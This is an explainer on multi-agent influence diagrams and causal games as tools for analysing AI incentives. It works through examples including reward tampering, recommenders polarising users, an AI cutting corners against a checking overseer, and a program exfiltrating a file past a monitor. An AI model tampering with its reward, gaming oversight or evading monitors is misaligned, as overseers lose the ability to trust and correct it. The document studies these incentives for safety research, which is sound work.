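# Multi-agent influence diagrams and causal games for analysing AI incentives

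## Background: graphs, causes and decisions

Multi-agent influence diagrams and causal games are graphical models of situations in which one or more agents make decisions. Their nodes stand for uncertain facts, decisions and payoffs, and the arrows between them show what depends on what and what each agent knows when it chooses. In a causal game the arrows also stand for cause and effect, so the model can be used to predict what would happen if someone changed part of the situation from outside. The framework draws on probability theory, causal inference as associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. Since 2019 a group of researchers, many of them at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, has used such diagrams to study the incentives a training objective gives an AI system.

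Suppose a company trains an algorithm to pick posts for a user and rewards it for clicks. The designers want the algorithm to match posts to the user's interests, not to feed the user polarising material until their clicks become more predictable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use this case to ask whether a system would gain anything by changing the person it serves. The same question applies to the system's reward signal, if the system can alter whatever computes it, and to an overseer who might correct the system or switch it off. The researchers wanted to answer the question before the system was built, using only its design: what the system observes, what it can affect, and what earns it reward.

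### Graphs and conditional independence

A Bayesian network is a graph of this kind without decisions or payoffs. Its nodes are random variables and its arrows never form a loop. Each node carries a table of probabilities for its own values, given the values of its parents, which are the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

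Much of a graph's content is in its missing arrows, because a missing arrow implies a conditional independence. Two variables X and Z are conditionally independent given Y if learning Z does not change the probability of X for someone who already knows Y.

Observing a common effect can make two independent causes informative about each other. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a woman who starts to sneeze while visiting a friend. She may have a cold, or the friend may have a cat, to which she is allergic, so the graph is Cold → Sneezing ← Cat allergy. Suppose, for illustration, that the two causes are independent, each has a 10% probability, and she sneezes exactly when at least one is present. Before she sneezes, learning about the cat doesn't change the probability of a cold. After she sneezes, that probability is 0.10/0.19, or about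 53%. If she then notices scratched furniture and concludes that she is reacting to a cat, it falls back to 10%. If she instead rules out the allergy, it rises to 100%.

The general test for such patterns is d-separation. A set of observed variables blocks a path between two nodes if the path contains either of the following:

- a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C whose middle variable belongs to the set;
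- a collider A → B ← C where neither B nor any descendant of B belongs to the set.

If the set blocks every path between the two nodes, it d-separates them, and they are conditionally independent whatever numbers the tables contain. If the set leaves a path open, the nodes are dependent for at least one choice of numbers, but not necessarily for the true one. A graph without numbers can therefore rule out a dependence or show that one is possible, but it cannot confirm one. The graphical tests for incentives have the same limitation.

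### Interventions and counterfactuals

A Bayesian network describes correlations, but a decision-maker also needs to know the effects of their actions. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013) illustrates the difference with smoking, which is correlated with lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer, taking it up raises a person's risk, but if a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, taking it up does not change the risk.

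Suppose, in the gene story, that one person in five carries the gene, that 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers smoke, and that 10% of carriers and 1% of non-carriers get cancer, whether or not they smoke. The cancer rate is then 5.5% among smokers and about 1.5% among non-smokers. But the overall rate would be 2.8% whether an experimenter made everyone smoke or stopped everyone from smoking.

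Pearl writes the experimenter's act as do(X = x). We compute its effect by deleting the arrows into X, fixing X at x, and leaving every other table unchanged. Here, this removes the arrow from gene to smoking, so a smoker is no more likely than anyone else to carry the gene. A network whose arrows support this operation is a causal Bayesian network. We cannot tell from observational data on smoking and cancer alone whether the right answer is 5.5% or 2.8%. The answer depends on the choice of graph, which the modeller has to defend.

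A structural causal model goes further by moving all the chance into background variables, one for each ordinary variable, and making every ordinary variable a fixed function of its parents and its background variable. In the recommender example, the system shows either political or apolitical posts, and the user ends up with polarised or moderate opinions. The background variable for opinion is the user's type. Using invented numbers, of every 100 users, 30 are impressionable and become polarised only if they see political posts, 20 are polarised whatever they see, and 50 stay moderate whatever they see. The posts users get do not depend on their type.

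Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, and the example has an answer for each. A prediction: how likely is a user to be polarised, given that we observe her reading political posts? 50%. An intervention: how many users would be polarised if the company showed everyone apolitical posts? 20%. The third level is the counterfactual. This particular user saw political posts and is polarised; would she be polarised if she had seen apolitical ones? Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, set out the standard calculation in three steps:

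1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the background variables. She must be either impressionable or polarised regardless, with probabilities 60% and 40%.
2. Action: set the posts to apolitical.
3. Prediction: run the functions forward. She is polarised with probability 40%.

That is twice the 20% for users in general, because what happened to her is evidence about her type.

Each level needs stronger assumptions than the one below. In a different population, 50 users in 100 might become polarised only by political posts, 20 only by apolitical ones, and 30 never. Every experiment on posts would give the same two figures as before, 50% and 20%. But in this population, a reader who became polarised after seeing political posts would certainly have stayed moderate if shown apolitical ones. Experiments can only show that the chance of this is between 60% and 100%, and a more exact figure depends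 on the modeller's assumptions about the functions. This matters for AI incentives because several definitions that safety researchers use are counterfactual.

### Decisions, payoffs and equilibrium

An influence diagram adds an agent to the network. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) starts with a network in which rain affects whether a sprinkler runs, and both affect whether the grass is green. The sprinkler becomes a decision node when its probability table is removed and an agent supplies a new one. The arrow from rain to sprinkler becomes an information link, so the agent knows whether it is raining when it chooses. The table that the agent supplies is its decision rule, which specifies the probability of each action given what the agent observes. All the decision rules of one agent make up its policy. A utility node holds a number that the agent wants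 to be large, and the remaining nodes are chance nodes.

Once the agent has a policy, the diagram is an ordinary network again, and one can compute the agent's expected utility, which is the average of its total utility weighted by probability. Suppose political posts earn four clicks from a polarised user and one from a moderate user, while apolitical posts earn two from either. Political posts then bring 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 clicks on average and apolitical posts bring 2, so a recommender that maximises clicks shows political posts.

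The structural model also shows why political posts earn more clicks. Suppose users saw political posts but kept the opinions they would have had after seeing apolitical ones. Only 20% would be polarised, and political posts would earn 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 clicks, fewer than apolitical posts. In this example, then, political posts earn more only because they change users' opinions. The definition of an incentive to control something uses nested comparisons like this one, in which one variable responds to a hypothetical act and another does not.

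This analysis requires causal arrows, but the arrows in ordinary influence diagrams need not be causal. Heckerman and Shachter describe a bet on a fair coin. If the diagram leaves out the coin, it needs no arrow from the bet to the win, because the chance of winning is one half whichever side the bettor picks. But on any given toss the bet determines whether the bettor wins, so a diagram that records only probabilities can omit a real effect. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows follow cause and effect.

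When there are several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give its agent higher expected utility while the other agents' policies stay the same. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. Here is an invented game between an AI system that may cut corners and an overseer who may check its work. The system's payoff comes first in each cell.

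| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **System does the work** | 2, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **System cuts corners** | 0, −1 | 3, −4 |

No pair of definite choices is stable. If the system cuts corners, the overseer should check, but if the overseer checks, the system should do the work. If the system does the work, the overseer should not check, and if the overseer does not check, the system should cut corners. In equilibrium, both sides randomise: the overseer checks one time in three and the system cuts corners one time in four, which leaves each side indifferent between its options.

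If a check lowers the overseer's payoff by 2 instead of 1, the overseer still checks one time in three in the new equilibrium, but the system now cuts corners half the time, even though its own payoffs have not changed. The two policies depend on each other and on the numbers in the game, and an ordinary influence diagram has no arrows to represent that dependence.

### From influence diagrams to causal games

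The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams in the mid-1970s. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall that the diagrams replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. They appealed to consultants largely because computers could process them and people without technical training could read them. Researchers in artificial intelligence were slower to adopt them, and Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, attributes their mild influence on automated reasoning to a lack of formal underpinning. Decision analysts had avoided the word "cause" because nobody had given them a precise definition. Heckerman and Shachter supplied one in 1994 and introduced the term "causal influence diagram". On their account, a variable has causes only relative to a set of available decisions. Their follow-up, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations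 for Causal Reasoning*, showed that influence diagrams in "canonical" form can also answer counterfactual questions.

In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2003) extended influence diagrams to several agents with a different aim, to compute equilibria. They divided the decision and utility nodes among the players and called the result a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID. A game tree, the usual picture of a game, has a branch for every possible sequence of moves, so it can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Koller and Milch also complained that traditional representations obscure much of the structure of real games.

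Safety researchers cared more about the second complaint than about speed. Two papers brought causal influence diagrams to AI safety. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) asked which variables an agent would benefit from observing or controlling. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) redrew the main proposals for safe advanced AI in the same notation.

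The textbook version of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, leaves out reward tampering. It treats the reward as a fixed function of the state of the world, so there is nothing to tamper with. In practice, a physical system computes the reward, and the agent may be able to interfere with it. The second 2019 paper gives the reward function its own node at each time step, so the diagram shows a path from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward. One proposed remedy has the agent judge imagined futures by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a later change to that function.

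The same paper considers a system that earns reward for accurate forecasts of a share price. If it predicts that the shares will be worthless in a week and traders believe it, the company could go bankrupt, which would make the forecast correct and earn the system full reward. The problem arises because the answer can affect the world, an influence that appears as an arrow in a causal graph but is missing from the formula for accuracy. A "counterfactual oracle" avoids this by scoring each answer against what would have happened if nobody had read it. Even stating this design requires Pearl's third level, counterfactuals.

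A game tree could in principle contain all of these possibilities, but it represents them as branches with payoffs at the tips. No single object in the tree stands for "the user's opinion" or "the reward function", so one has to compare the numbers at the tips to discover that a payoff does not depend on some variable.

The diagrams achieve this clarity by idealising the agent. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour also depends on the training algorithm and the task specification, and that errors due to limited reasoning or adversarial inputs do not show up prominently in such an analysis. A diagram can establish which behaviour would benefit a system that optimises well, but empirical evidence is needed to tell whether a given system has learned that behaviour.

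The single-agent diagrams also did not model agents who adapt to one another. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) returned to MAIDs and worked out how they relate to game trees, but did not address causation. In a longer 2023 paper, Hammond and colleagues made the arrows of a MAID causal and added nodes for the policies themselves, so that a change such as the more expensive check can alter what each agent decides to do. They called the resulting models causal games.

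## Multi-agent influence diagrams: a game drawn as a graph

A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, has the chance, decision and utility nodes of an influence diagram, joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each decision or utility node belongs to one agent, and chance nodes belong to none. Each chance or utility node has a probability table, and the agents supply the tables for their decision nodes. Hammond and colleagues take this definition from Koller and Milch.

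As in a single-agent diagram, an arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it chooses. Without the arrow, the agent chooses without knowing that value. These arrows show information, not timing, so an agent that moves second without seeing the first move is in the same position as one that moves simultaneously.

Let π_D be the decision rule at a decision D. A policy profile π gathers the decision rules of all the agents, and it fixes the probability of every complete outcome:

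$$P^{\pi}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{d},\mathbf{u})=\prod_{V\in \mathbf{X}\cup\mathbf{U}}P(v\mid \mathrm{pa}_V)\;\prod_{D\in\mathbf{D}}\pi_D(d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$$

Here **X**, **D** and **U** are the chance, decision and utility nodes. This is the product formula for a Bayesian network, with decision rules in place of the missing tables, so a policy profile turns a MAID into an ordinary Bayesian network. Each agent's expected utility includes only that agent's utility nodes.

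### Two robots in a warehouse

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the definition with two robots. Robot one fulfils orders and moves either quickly or slowly. A quick move breaks something with probability 1/3, and a slow move breaks nothing. Robot two sees how robot one moves, but not whether anything has broken, and then either patrols or stays put. A patrol repairs any damage, but with probability 1/2 it also gets in robot one's way and stops it from completing the order. Robot one earns 5 for a quick order or 2 for a slow one, and loses 3 for a breakage. Robot two earns 6 if nothing is broken at the end, and loses 1 for patrolling.

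The graph has five nodes: the decisions Speed and Patrol, the chance node Breakage, and the utilities U₁ and U₂. The story gives these arrows:

- Speed → Patrol, which is an information link;
- Speed → Breakage;
- Speed, Breakage and Patrol → U₁;
- Breakage and Patrol → U₂.

No arrow runs from Speed to U₂ because speed affects robot two's payoff only through breakages. Obstruction has no node, so U₁ averages over it.

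Suppose robot one tosses a fair coin to choose its speed, and robot two patrols only after a quick move. Given these rules, we can calculate ordinary probabilities. The probability that something breaks is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. An observer who sees only that robot two is patrolling can infer that robot one moved quickly, and should raise the probability of a breakage to 1/3.

To work out how the robots should act, we need their average payoffs for each pair of actions. Robot two gets 6 − 1 = 5 if it patrols, whatever robot one did. If it doesn't patrol, it gets 6 after a slow order and 2/3 × 6 = 4 after a quick one. Robot one gets 2 for a slow order with no patrol, 1/2 × 2 = 1 for a slow order with a patrol, and 5 − 1/3 × 3 = 4 for a quick order with no patrol.

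The remaining case is a quick order with a patrol. The stated numbers give robot one 1/2 × 5 − 1/3 × 3 = 1.5, but the paper's figure has 2. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, repeats the 2. It would be correct if robot one paid for breakages only on orders it completed, since 1/2 × (5 − 1) = 2, but the description contains no such condition. The published payoffs, with robot one's first, are:

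| | Robot two patrols | Robot two stays put |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot one moves quickly** | 2, 5 (the stated numbers give 1.5, 5) | 4, 4 |
| **Robot one moves slowly** | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Suppose robot two always patrols. Then robot one does best to move quickly under either version of the payoffs. If robot one moves quickly, robot two does best to patrol, which gives it a payoff of 5 instead of 4. So "quick, always patrol" is a Nash equilibrium.

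But robot two would not follow its rule if robot one moved slowly. The rule is to patrol after a slow move, which would give robot two 5, while staying put would give it 6. This does not violate the Nash condition because robot one never moves slowly in this equilibrium, so the bad instruction does not lower robot two's payoff. Game theorists call such an instruction a non-credible threat, though the name fits loosely here because the threat pushes robot one towards the move that is worse for robot two.

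A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the policies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that one can solve without the rest. One subgame here begins after robot one moves quickly and another after it moves slowly. Robot two should patrol in the first and stay put in the second, so robot one compares a quick order with a patrol to a slow order without one. If the quick order is worth 1.5, robot one moves slowly and gets 2, and this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the quick order is worth 2, robot one is indifferent, and moving quickly, moving slowly and any random mixture of the two are all subgame-perfect.

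Hammond and colleagues also apply a stricter test, trembling-hand perfection, which requires a policy to remain a best response when the other agents make rare mistakes. Suppose robot two does the wrong thing with a small probability ε after a quick move and ε′ after a slow one. With the published payoffs, a quick move earns 2 + 2ε and a slow one 2 − ε′, so robot one should move quickly. With the stated numbers, a quick move earns 1.5 + 2.5ε, so a slow move is still better as long as mistakes are rare. The half-point difference in one cell reverses the prediction and can't be detected from the graph.

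### Which decisions matter to which

We could work out robot two's best rule without knowing robot one's, but not the other way round. Koller and Milch formalise this asymmetry as strategic relevance. A decision D′ is strategically relevant to a decision D if changing only the rule at D′ can make a best rule at D no longer best.

The definition needs a proviso for threats like robot two's. "Always patrol" is a best rule while robot one moves quickly, and it stops being one if robot one switches to moving slowly. But robot two only has to correct an instruction it had never used, and it could have had the right instruction from the start. So D′ counts as relevant only if the old rule fails after the change *and* so does every rule that agrees with it in the situations that could arise before the change. Hammond and colleagues state the proviso in terms of the situations that can arise *after*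 the change. That must be a slip, because it would make robot one's rule relevant to robot two, which contradicts the graphical test in the same paper.

The test, called s-reachability, replaces a search through all possible rules. To find out whether D′ is relevant to D:

1. Add a new node R with a single arrow, R → D′. It stands for the decision rule at D′. (Causal games keep such nodes in the graph permanently.)
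2. Find the utility nodes that belong to the agent who decides at D and that are descendants of D.
3. Check whether D and its parents together d-separate R from those utility nodes. If they do, D′ is not relevant to D, whatever the numbers. If they don't, D′ is relevant to D for at least some choice of numbers.

The test works because, to evaluate an action, an agent that knows the values of D's parents needs only the probabilities of the payoffs that the action can affect. The rule at D′ matters only if it can still change those probabilities.

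We first check whether robot two needs to know robot one's decision rule. We add R₁ → Speed and look for open paths from R₁ to U₂, given Patrol and its only parent, Speed. Every path out of R₁ begins R₁ → Speed and continues along an arrow out of Speed, so Speed is the middle of a chain. Since we are holding Speed fixed, it blocks all of these paths. Robot two doesn't need to know robot one's rule because it already observes robot one's decision.

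For robot one, we add R₂ → Patrol and look for open paths from R₂ to U₁ given Speed, which has no parents. The path R₂ → Patrol → U₁ is open, so robot two's rule is relevant to robot one.

The relevance graph has an arrow from each relevant decision to the decision it matters for. Here it has one arrow, from Patrol to Speed, so we should solve Patrol first. (In their 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues draw these arrows in the opposite direction.)

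Now suppose a wall prevents robot two from seeing robot one, which removes the arrow from Speed to Patrol. We no longer hold Speed fixed when we test robot two's decision, so the path R₁ → Speed → Breakage → U₂ is open. Each decision is relevant to the other, so the relevance graph contains a loop. With the payoffs in the table, though, robot one does better by moving quickly whether or not robot two patrols, so it can ignore robot two's rule. The only equilibrium is a quick move and a patrol. The loop is there because the test uses only the graph, and with other payoffs robot one's best choice could depend on robot two's rule.

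An agent that sees another agent's move may still need to know the decision rule that produced it. In a second example, which Fox describes as a variation on Michael Spence's job-market signalling game, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is hard-working. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away.

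The relevant path is R → University ← Temperament → firm's payoff. University is a collider on this path, so the system opens the path by observing it, just as observing the sneeze linked the cold to the cat. A degree is evidence of hard work only if hard workers are more likely than lazy ones to get one, and that depends on the worker's rule. The worker's best rule also depends on the hiring rule, so neither can be worked out first. When the two temperaments are equally common, Fox finds three kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody goes to university; in another, everybody does; and in the third, half of the hard workers go and none of the lazy ones do.

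Koller and Milch used relevance to compute equilibria in pieces. Decisions that depend on one another, directly or through a chain, go into the same group. The groups cannot form a loop, so there is always one that depends on no other. We solve that group, treat its decision rules as ordinary probability tables, and move on to the next. In the original game, the robots' decisions form two groups of one each, while the decisions of the worker and the hiring system form a single group of two.

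The saving can be exponential, because the computation needed to solve a game tree depends on the tree's size. Software by Hammond and colleagues follows a modified version of this procedure. It picks the best rule when a group has only one decision, and converts larger groups to game trees for a standard solver. Koller and Milch also showed that a MAID never needs more space than the matching tree, if its tables are stored compactly. The hiring decision, for example, appears at four nodes in the job-market tree but only once in the MAID.

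### What agents remember

Each agent so far has made one decision. An agent that makes several may forget things between them, and a MAID represents this by leaving out arrows. An agent has perfect recall if we can order its decisions so that, at each one, it knows all its earlier decisions and everything it knew when it made them.

Sufficient recall is a weaker condition, requiring only that the relevance graph, restricted to the agent's own decisions, has no loop. For example, a robot might choose a route through each of two unconnected aisles and earn a separate payoff in each. It has sufficient recall even if it forgets the first choice before making the second, because neither choice affects the payoff in the other aisle.

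These conditions matter because of how agents randomise. Under the policies defined above, which game theorists call behavioural, an agent randomises afresh at each decision. Under a mixed policy, it makes one random draw at the start, which selects a complete plan for all its decisions. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed policies, but not in behavioural ones. With perfect recall, any mixed policy has a behavioural policy that produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so the guarantee extends to behavioural policies. Sufficient recall does not ensure that equivalence, but it still guarantees an equilibrium in behavioural policies. Hammond and colleagues find this result implicit in Koller and Milch's proof that their algorithm converges.

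Without sufficient recall, a game may have no equilibrium in behavioural policies, as this invented example shows. A program sends a stolen file out of a network in two halves and chooses channel A or channel B for each. When it sends the second half, it doesn't remember which channel it used for the first. A monitor can watch only one channel, which it chooses without seeing the program's choices. The program wins if both halves get past the monitor, and otherwise the monitor wins.

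Let p and q be the probabilities that the program sends the first and second halves through A. If the monitor watches B, the program wins with probability pq, and if the monitor watches A, it wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so at least one of them is at most 1/4. A monitor that plays a best response therefore limits the program's chance of winning to at most 1/4. But any monitor policy leaves one of the channels unwatched at least half the time, so the program could win with probability at least 1/2 by sending both halves through that channel. The two sides can therefore never both be playing best responses.

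With a mixed policy, the program could toss a coin once and send both halves the same way. It would win half the time against a monitor that also tossed a coin, and neither could do better. But the coin would link two choices that the graph treats as independent. If the program could instead remember its first choice, the graph would have an arrow from the first choice to the second, the loop in the relevance graph would disappear, and there would be an equilibrium in behavioural policies. For agents that forget, Fox shows how to solve the game with mixed policies or with correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal can coordinate decisions. However, if even one agent lacks sufficient recall, a subgame-perfect equilibrium may not exist, even in mixed policies.

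The result also depends on who owns the decisions. Suppose two programs each send one half of the file, and both gain if the whole file gets out. The arrows and probabilities are the same as before, but the game now has an equilibrium in behavioural policies, in which all three agents toss coins and the file gets out a quarter of the time. Neither program can improve on this alone, whereas a single owner could change both choices together. Because the arrows don't show whether two decisions belong to one forgetful agent or to two agents with the same goal, the modeller has to decide.

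### Why a MAID can have more subgames than a tree

In a game tree, a subgame consists of a node and everything below it. It must not split an information set, which is a group of nodes that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. For a MAID, Hammond and colleagues define a subgame in two steps. The first is to choose a set of nodes that meets two conditions:

- if the table or decision rule of some node is relevant to a decision in the set, that node is in the set too (the s-reachability test works for chance and utility nodes as well);
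- if two nodes are in the set, so is every node on a directed path between them.

The second step is to fix the values of the nodes outside the set. For the robots, the smallest set that contains a decision consists of Patrol, Breakage and U₂. Fixing Speed at quick or slow gives two subgames, which match the two in the tree.

In the job-market example, the MAID can reveal subgames that the tree does not. Suppose the firm has a vacancy for which only the degree matters, not the worker's temperament. In the tree, only the firm's payoffs change. The hiring system still cannot tell a hard-working graduate from a lazy one, so its information sets still connect the two main branches, and the tree has no subgame smaller than the whole game. In the MAID, the arrow from Temperament to the firm's payoff disappears, which removes the open path through the collider. The worker's rule is no longer relevant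 to the hiring decision, so we can solve that decision separately for graduates and for non-graduates. Hammond and colleagues find three sets of nodes, each smaller than the whole graph, that give two subgames each.

The extra subgames can rule out equilibria that the tree allows. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that the firm gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 1 by turning a graduate away and loses 2 by hiring a non-graduate. The policies "never go to university" and "hire nobody" then form a Nash equilibrium, because a worker who went to university would pay for it and still get no job, and a system that meets only non-graduates does best by rejecting them. Since the tree has no smaller subgame, this equilibrium also counts as subgame-perfect there. It is not subgame-perfect in the MAID, because in the subgame where the worker has a degree, the firm loses 1 when it could have gained 3.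 The only subgame-perfect equilibrium in the MAID is for the system to hire only graduates and for every worker to go to university. A hard worker then gets 4 and a lazy one gets 3.

Trembling-hand perfection would also reject "hire nobody" in the tree, because workers would occasionally go to university by mistake, and the employer would be worse off turning graduates away. But the MAID also lets us solve the hiring decision by itself, and Fox reports that extra subgames of this kind can, in the best case, make finding an equilibrium exponentially faster.

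## Causal games: changes that agents know of and changes they do not

Suppose a government sends every worker in the job-market example to university. If the firm knows about this, it can change its hiring system before the graduates apply. If it doesn't, the system keeps using a rule that suited workers who chose for themselves whether to go. The worker's payoff can differ greatly between the two cases, and we can't calculate either payoff from a MAID alone, because its arrows only have to represent the probabilities correctly, and those may change once someone intervenes.

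Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network under any policies the agents choose. This lets us compute the effect of a do() intervention as before. For instance, an intervention that sends a worker to university doesn't change her temperament.

We can also use a structural causal game to answer counterfactual questions, because once the agents have chosen their decision rules, the game becomes a structural causal model with independent background variables.

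### The job market in numbers

The worker is again hard-working with probability 1/2, and the hiring system still sees only whether she has a degree. The payoffs, with the worker's first, are:

| | System hires | System rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard-working, goes** | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| **Hard-working, does not go** | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| **Lazy, goes** | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| **Lazy, does not go** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

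If an applicant is hard-working with probability h, hiring her earns the firm 3h − 2(1 − h) on average and rejecting her earns −h. The two are equal at h = 1/3, so the system should hire anyone whose chance of being hard-working is above one third. There are three families of equilibria:

- Nobody goes. The system hires all non-graduates, since half of them are hard-working. It would hire a graduate with some probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1 because no graduates apply. The worker gets 5.
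- Some go. Half of the hard workers go and none of the lazy ones do. The system hires every graduate and 4/5 of non-graduates. A hard worker gets 4 either way. A lazy one gets 4 by staying away and would get 3 by going. The worker's expected payoff is 4.
- Everybody goes. The system hires all graduates, and would hire a non-graduate with some probability of at most 3/5. A lazy worker gets 3 by going and could get no more by staying away. The worker's expected payoff is 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 3 = 7/2.

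### Adding the reasons for a rule to the graph

If only one worker in five were hard-working, the system would stop hiring everyone in the nobody-goes case. But no arrow in the MAID leads from the share of hard workers to the hiring rule. Hammond and colleagues add such arrows by giving each variable an extra parent, called its mechanism variable. For a chance or utility node, the mechanism variable holds the probability table. For a decision node, it holds the decision rule. They call the original variables object-level variables. If **m** collects the values of all the mechanism variables, the probability of a complete outcome is

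$$P(\mathbf v\mid \mathbf m)=\prod_{V}P(v\mid \mathrm{pa}_V,m_V)$$

The graph with the mechanism variables drawn in is the mechanised graph. In the job market it has five of them: the share of hard workers, the worker's payoffs, the firm's payoffs, the worker's rule and the hiring rule. Each has an arrow to its own object-level variable. Further arrows run into the two decision rules:

- the share of hard workers, the worker's payoffs and the hiring rule → the worker's rule;
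- the share of hard workers, the firm's payoffs and the worker's rule → the hiring rule.

Whether each rule is good depends on the other, so arrows run both ways between them and the mechanism part of the graph contains a cycle. The object-level part has no cycle, because the worker acts and then the system responds. Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, changing when a sprinkler runs doesn't change how grass responds to water. Hammond and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in games.

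With a cycle, we can't compute the rules one after another, so we need to know which combinations of rules can occur together. A rationality relation provides this for each decision. Given the values of the other mechanisms, it specifies which decision rules the agent may choose, and it must always allow at least one. If agents play best responses, the relation for a decision D of agent i is

$$r_D(\pi_{-D},\theta)=\underset{\hat\pi_D}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi_D,\,\pi_{-D})}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf U^i}U\Big]$$

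where π₋D stands for all the other decision rules and θ for the tables of the chance and utility nodes.

The result is a set of rules because several may tie for best. In the some-go equilibrium, a non-graduate is hard-working with probability 1/3, so every hiring rate for non-graduates is a best response. But half of the hard workers go in this equilibrium, so they must be indifferent about going, and only a hiring rate of 4/5 makes them indifferent.

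A policy profile that satisfies every rationality relation is a rational outcome. When agents play best responses and each makes one decision, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. A game may have many rational outcomes or none, so a causal question has a set of answers, one for each rational outcome that fits the question. The set is empty if none fits.

For agents with several decisions, the formula above is weaker than the Nash condition because it adjusts one decision at a time. The forgetful program that sends out a stolen file in two halves is an example. If it tosses a coin for each half and the monitor also tosses a coin, changing either of the program's decisions alone gains nothing, so this counts as a rational outcome under the formula. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the program could do better by changing both decisions together.

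The relation can also describe agents that don't optimise perfectly. Hammond and colleagues mention agents that accept any payoff within some margin ε of the best, and agents that always choose at random. If an agent's decision rule doesn't depend on anything else, its decision-rule variable has no incoming arrows.

### Which mechanisms matter

A mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change which rules the agent may choose. The firm's payoffs aren't relevant to the worker's decision rule in this sense. They influence the hiring rule, but once that rule is given, the worker doesn't need to know them.

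Koller and Milch's strategic relevance compares only decision rules and assumes one standard of rationality, which corresponds to subgame perfection. Hammond and colleagues extend it to every mechanism, and to other rationality relations, with the following procedure:

1. Find the smallest set of probabilities that settles whether a rule at D is rational.
2. Draw the graph with just one arrow out of each mechanism variable, to its own object-level variable.
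3. Use d-separation to check whether a mechanism can affect any of those probabilities. If it can, draw an arrow from it to the rule at D.

For strategic relevance, the probabilities in step 1 are those of the payoffs that D can affect, given the agent's action and observations. This yields s-reachability, the test from the previous section. For best responses, we also need the probabilities of the observations, because a best response can prescribe any action in a situation that never arises.

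The two standards therefore give different graphs for the job market. If every worker were lazy, the worker's rule could prescribe any action for hard workers and still be a best response. So under best responses there is an arrow from the share of hard workers to the worker's rule. Under strategic relevance there is no such arrow, because what a rule prescribes for situations that never arise is ignored.

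### Learning that a worker went

Suppose we learn that a worker went to university and want to predict her expected payoff. A MAID is enough for this because it is a prediction. We discard the equilibria in which nobody goes to university, since they are inconsistent with what we learned. In the equilibrium in which some workers go, she must be hard-working, and the system hires her, so she gets 4. In the equilibria in which everybody goes, the system also hires her, but she is as likely to be lazy as hard-working, so she gets 7/2 on average. The answer is the set {7/2, 4}.

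Suppose instead we learn that the worker's rule is to go regardless of her temperament. Then only the equilibria in which everybody goes remain, and the answer is 7/2. Learning an agent's rule can eliminate more equilibria than learning what it did on one occasion.

To get a single answer, one can take the lowest or highest value in the set, or check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium. One can also assign probabilities to the equilibria and average the values, but the game doesn't supply those probabilities.

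### Sending workers to university in secret

Suppose someone makes the worker go to university without the firm knowing. This is a post-policy intervention, which fixes an object-level variable after the agents have chosen their policies, so the equilibria don't change. The hiring system still reacts to the degree but uses its old rule.

We learn nothing about the worker's temperament by forcing her to go to university, so going lowers her payoff by an average of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2. If the system hires graduates with probability a, her expected payoff is 5a − 3/2. This is 7/2 in the some-go and everybody-goes equilibria, where a = 1, and 5q − 3/2 in the nobody-goes equilibria, where a = q.

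The preprint by Hammond and colleagues gives the answer as {−3/2, 7/2}, but these are only the endpoints, where q is 0 or 1. Their definition includes the answer from every equilibrium, and q can take any value from 0 to 1, so the full answer is every number from −3/2 to 7/2. If q is 1/2, for example, the worker gets 1.

The low values depend on the system rejecting graduates that it never meets in equilibrium. Subgame perfection can't exclude this, because the job-market game has no smaller subgame. Trembling-hand perfection can't either, because it allows different patterns of mistakes. Suppose workers occasionally go to university by mistake. If hard-working and lazy workers do so equally often, half of these graduates are hard-working and the system should hire them. If lazy workers do so more than twice as often, fewer than a third are hard-working and the system should reject them.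 The modeller therefore needs some other reason to choose a value of q.

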